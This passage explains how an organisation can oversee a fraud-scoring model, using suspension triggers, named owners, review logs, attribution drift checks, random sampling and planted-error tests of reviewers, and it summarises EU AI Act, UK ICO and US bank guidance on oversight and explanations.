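Amsterdam had two criteria for its pilot, an absence of bias and better performance than caseworkers, and its staff still disagreed about whether to stop. Numerical limits leave less room for argument, especially if the organisation sets them before anyone has seen the results. The retailer's might look like this:

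| Level | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | A main input is wrong | Correct it and score the payment again |
| One payment | The probability of fraud is between 8% and 56% after the reviewer's checks | Escalate |
| A class | Reviewers release ten payments in a week for the same reason | Add the missing fact to the model's data, or change the instructions |
| A class | 66 or fewer frauds among 200 held payments, when the scores predicted 80 | Call every customer in the class before refusing, and look for the cause |
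| The model | The share of zeros or blanks in a main input doubles within a day | Suspend the scores until someone finds the reason |
| The model | Fewer than 8% of held payments in a month are frauds | Stop holding payments because of the score |
| The model | The system refuses honest foreign customers at more than 1.5 times the rate for honest domestic ones, by more than chance would explain | Use the model only for domestic orders until the team has repaired it |

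The limit is set below the expected 80 frauds, at 66, to allow for chance. If the scores are right, the number of frauds among 200 such payments will usually be within 14 of 80, and will be 66 or fewer about once in 40 checks. A manager who checks ten classes every month can therefore expect about three false alarms a year. The 8% limit is the point below which even calling the customer costs more than releasing the payment.

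The trigger for zeros and blanks is there because chargebacks can take weeks to arrive, and a fault like Allegheny County's could distort thousands of scores in the meantime. The last trigger specifies one measure of fairness because people could otherwise pick whichever measure supports what they already want to do.

Each trigger for suspending the model also needs a plan for when the model is off, conditions for switching it back on, and the name of the person who may switch it off and on. A false alarm about a class of customers leads to some unnecessary phone calls, but suspending the model is much more expensive. If the retailer releases every payment while the model is off, it loses the $5.76 per payment that refusing the riskiest ones saves, or $57,600 for every 10,000 payments. It should therefore require stronger evidence to suspend the model than to call a class of customers, except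 when the input data are plainly broken.

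## Organising oversight and watching the model in use

A rule such as "stop holding payments if fewer than 8% of them are frauds" works only if someone counts the frauds and has the power to act on the count. Many organisations arrange neither when they introduce a model, because they treat it as a new tool that staff will pick up.

### What has to be in place before a warning arrives

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* describes two manufacturers. One is a German carmaker, whose chassis division of about 1,500 people introduced software to predict machine breakdowns. In testing, many of its warnings were false. Each warning meant a plant operator had to inspect a machine, so operators let warnings pile up and picked out those that seemed urgent.

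Managers considered allowing only a few "key users" to adjust the system, because they feared that operators would change the thresholds to reduce their own maintenance work. Operators objected that key users would not know the machines well enough to recognise a false warning. The chapter favours letting operators try a change, then having a team of operators, foremen and specialists check it against past cases and decide whether to keep it. That seems a sensible answer to both worries, as long as the team records its decisions.

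The other company makes pumps and monitors them for its customers. When its model flags an unusual sensor reading, a data analyst works out which data triggered the alarm, and a service technician judges whether they point to a fault or to something rare but normal. If they understand the cause, they add a rule for it to the company's conventional monitoring software, which can display the rule with any alarm it raises. The analysts also attend weekly meetings with the developers.

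The evidence from the carmaker consists of company documents and four interviews, and the chapter doesn't measure how many breakdowns either company prevented. But the cases show what tends to be missing. At the retailer, the arrangements might be:

| Needed | At the retailer | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | The payments manager, with a deputy for weekends | Everyone assumes someone else is dealing with the warning |
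| Authority to suspend | The owner can switch off the scores without asking the sales director | The model keeps running while people wait for permission |
| Time to review | Three minutes per held payment, included in the staffing plan | Reviewers accept recommendations to keep up |
| Protection for staff who overrule | No penalty for releasing a fraud after a reasonable, recorded check | Refusing becomes the safe choice for the reviewer |
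| A fallback | Last week's data tables and a few simple rules, which staff have practised using | The owner hesitates to stop the model |
| A route to developers | A weekly meeting at which a data scientist answers each report | Reviewers correct the same mistake every week |

Herrmann argues that many employees will reject an AI's output only if their organisation protects or encourages such decisions. He also thinks people should be able to interrupt a system without switching it off entirely. Some truck drivers switch off their emergency braking when cars cut in from a slip road, then forget to switch it back on. He proposes a button that pauses the system for a set time, after which it resumes and signals that it has done so.

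The retailer could similarly pause the scores for one class of payments for 24 hours. They should resume after that only if the owner approves, because a faulty data table may still be faulty the next day. Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete system of this kind, so there is no evidence on how well it would work.

### What to log

The log should cover every reviewed case, including those where the reviewer agreed with the model. Without them, nobody can calculate how often reviewers overrule it. Here is one entry:

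| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | 40%, model version 12, recommendation: refuse |
| Explanation shown | New delivery address, foreign connection |
| Decision | Released after 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Reason and evidence | Customer has moved to Portugal (help-desk note, 3 March) |
| Later outcome | No chargeback after 120 days |

A reason such as "looks fine" is useless to a data scientist. "Customer has moved" identifies a fact that the model lacks.

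The team should then calculate false positive and false negative rates for each group of customers every month. Recent payments will look safer than they are because some chargebacks have not arrived yet. If 60% of chargebacks usually arrive within a month, 30 chargebacks on last month's payments point to about 50 frauds in all.

Organisations often can't count errors by ethnicity or health because they don't hold that information. The July 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act allows them to process such data in exceptional cases to detect bias. They must show that no other data would be enough, restrict access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

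### When an input's share doubles

The team can calculate attributions on the day of a payment, long before any chargeback. Suppose it tracks how many points a foreign connection adds to scores, averaged over all payments. In the retailer's readable model, a foreign connection adds 16 points if the delivery address is new and 8.5 if it is the usual one. One payment in five goes to a new address, so a foreign connection adds an average of 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 8.5 = 10 points when there is one. One payment in five comes over a foreign connection, so the average over all payments is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points.

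One Monday, the figure is 4. The supplier of the lookup table has changed the country field, and for mobile connections it now gives the country where the network's owner is based. A quarter of domestic connections therefore appear as foreign. For every 10,000 payments, this has the following effect:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Connections recorded as foreign | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Points added per payment | 2 | 4 |
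| Payments held | 400 | 800 |
| Frauds among them | 160 | 210 |
| Honest payments among them | 240 | 590 |

If reviewers refuse the extra 400 payments, the retailer stops 50 more frauds, which saves $30,000, but blocks 350 more honest customers, which costs $56,000. This net loss of $26,000 for every 10,000 payments continues until someone notices, and chargebacks won't show that honest customers are being blocked.

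A data scientist sees that the change began when the new table was loaded, and that nearly all the connections whose country changed are mobile. The owner restores the previous table. The team scores the held payments again, and reviewers release those whose scores drop to 12.5%. The retailer asks the supplier to announce such changes in future.

The result depends on how the team sets up the calculation. SHAP compares each payment with a reference set, here last year's payments. If the team had used the current week's payments instead, foreign connections would have seemed less unusual and the figure would have risen only to 3.

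A simple count of foreign connections would also have flagged the problem. Attributions are more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, where something in the data changes almost every week, because they show which changes affect the scores.

A rise in the points added by new addresses can be a false alarm. In December, the share of payments going to new addresses doubles from 20% to 40%, because customers are sending presents and thieves are more active. The average points added per payment for a new address double from 1.6 to 3.2, and the system again holds 800 payments in 10,000. This time the addresses are correct. Reviewers call the cardholders for a random 100 of the held payments and find 38 frauds, compared with the 40 predicted by the scores. The same calls would have found about 26 in the case of the faulty table.

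The model is therefore as accurate as before, and the retailer needs more reviewers for the season. Releasing all 800 payments instead of refusing them would cost the retailer $115,200. Comparing each week with the same week of the previous year would prevent some of these alarms.

Attributions can miss a rise in fraud. Suppose thieves take over customers' accounts and order over domestic connections to the usual address. Of every 10,000 payments, 6,400 have these two features, and the number of frauds among them rises from 400 to 800. The inputs and the model are the same as before, so every average attribution is the same too. To detect the rise, the team has to wait for chargebacks or investigate a sample of payments.

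Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. If a faulty table lists 500 domestic connections as foreign and 500 foreign ones as domestic, the average may hardly change, even though 1,000 payments have the wrong score.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The decisions an organisation makes with a model determine which of the model's mistakes appear in its records. A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan, and a welfare office doesn't find errors in files it doesn't open.

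This also affects the next version of the model. Suppose the retailer refuses all 400 payments that score 40%. If it records them as frauds, the new model will learn that such payments are always fraudulent, when only 160 of them were. If it leaves them out, the new model will have no examples of a new address combined with a foreign connection. The model might then add the two separate effects, giving 6.25 + 6.25 + 8.75 = 21.25%. That is below the 30% threshold, so the system would release payments of which 40% are frauds.

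To correct this, the retailer can investigate a random sample of payments without the model. It should include both held and released payments, and the reviewers shouldn't see the score, the explanation or which group a payment belongs to. For 10,000 payments:

| | Payments | Sampled | Frauds found | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held | 400 | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| Released | 9,600 | 100 | 9 | 864 |

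Each sampled payment has to count for the number of payments it represents, which is 4 in the first row and 96 in the second. This gives about 1,024 frauds, or 10% of all payments. Pooling the 200 sampled payments without these weights would give 24.5%.

The second row is still a rough estimate. With 9 frauds in a sample of 100 payments, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to 1,600 per 10,000 payments. If the retailer repeats the sample every week and still finds 9% after ten weeks, the range narrows to about 700 to 1,050.

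A call to the cardholder can confirm within a day whether most payments are genuine. A lender has no such check, so it has to lend to a small random group of applicants it would normally reject and wait to see who repays. In welfare, random checks burden people whom nobody suspects, so the office should keep them few and light.

### When oversight becomes a formality

Reviewers may approve whatever the screen recommends even when all these arrangements exist on paper. Four signs suggest this, but each could also have a harmless cause:

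| Sign | Possible harmless cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers hardly ever overrule the model | The model is hardly ever wrong | Plant errors that a careful reviewer would catch |
| Reviews take only a few seconds | The task is quick, as it was for the factory workers inspecting circuit boards | Time some careful reviews and compare the total time needed with the hours available |
| Every file contains an explanation | Reviewers use the explanations | Hide them in a random half of test cases and see whether reviewers check or decide differently |
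| The reviewer gets the blame for a wrong decision | The reviewer was careless | Give the same case to several colleagues, with the same information and time |

The retailer knows that about 60% of its held payments are legitimate. Even if reviewers could clear only a quarter of those from the records, they should release about 60 of every 400 held payments, so something is probably wrong if they release only four.

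To test whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes, the manager can create 30 dummy payments from old orders and give each a wrong input that a reviewer could discover, such as a domestic connection listed as foreign. The manager mixes them into the queue over a month, along with 30 dummy payments that the system is right to hold. Without the second set, a reviewer who released every payment would get a perfect score. Reviewers should know that test cases exist, but not which payments they are.

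A reviewer who catches 24 of the 30 errors and refuses most of the real frauds is clearly checking. If a reviewer catches none, their true detection rate is unlikely to be above 10%, and the manager should find out why before blaming anyone. Reviewing 400 payments a week carefully, at three minutes each, takes 20 hours. If the retailer has set aside only eight hours, each payment gets 72 seconds, and more training won't solve the problem.

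An organisation can test whether reviewers need explanations by hiding them, since a stored explanation shows only that the software produced it. If reviewers open the same records and make the same decisions without the explanations, the explanations are only serving as a record for auditors.

A similar test applies to blame. If three of four colleagues make the same mistake on the same case, the organisation has to change the screen, the workload or the instructions, because punishing the first reviewer will not prevent the next mistake.

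### Legal duties and their dates

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it.

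The article mentions explanations only as an example, in a reference to "the interpretation tools and methods available", and doesn't require any particular method. A system might not need a SHAP chart to comply, and having one might not be enough if its users can't understand it.

Article 26, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, deployers must also monitor the system and, if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend it and inform the authorities. The firm adds that they must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short to learn from the outcomes of decisions, since a borrower can take years to default.

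Neither article sets a minimum review time or a way to measure whether oversight works. Damen, Wiersma and colleagues, in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, report the criticism that EU law requires human involvement without defining how to make it effective. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause overreliance. A provider can warn reviewers about overreliance, but the deployer decides how many cases they must review per hour.

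If a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly harms someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

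The right does not include being told how often the system is wrong. Damen and colleagues built an example credit model that classed 59 of 200 loans as bad risks, although 38 of those 59 were good. For one loan, the main reasons in the explanation were a low current-account balance and the borrower's youth. An applicant could receive a clear and faithful explanation of this kind without learning that nearly two-thirds of the model's bad-risk classifications were wrong.

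The July 2026 amendment left Articles 14, 26 and 86 unchanged but postponed the first two:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| The same duties for systems already in use on those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
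| The same duties for systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date |

The postponement does not cover Article 86, because it is in a different chapter. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't take effect until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can rely on the article before then.

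EU data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in this position can demand to know how the system actually used their data to reach the result. A counterfactual explanation, which shows how far different data would have changed the result, may be enough, but a mathematical formula or a description of every step is not. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

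The ruling leaves open which counterfactuals a company has to show, so the company could choose the least embarrassing one. Because the right covers automated decisions, a company might also avoid it by pointing to a human reviewer. A regulator would then have good reason to ask for the results of planted-error tests. The law may also change, since Freshfields expects agreement on a separate EU package on data and cybersecurity in the first half of 2027.

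In the United Kingdom, *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, guidance from the data protection regulator (the ICO), gives product managers the job of setting the requirements for explanations. The staff who use the model weigh the explanations alongside other evidence. An organisation that buys a system remains primarily responsible for ensuring it can produce explanations. Senior managers should expect "assurances" from the product manager that the explanations are adequate. These assurances give them little help in finding mistakes, and Rajiv's managers had much the same problem. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act.

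American bank regulators replaced their 2011 rules on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed. It also advises banks to compare outputs with real outcomes, keep monitoring models in use, and name the people responsible. These principles also cover purchased models, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

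Explanations have a small part in the guidance, which mentions "interpretability measures" as one practical way to assess a model's design when its theory is hard to evaluate. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and agents, so a bank that lets an agent write risk memos has to work out its own controls.
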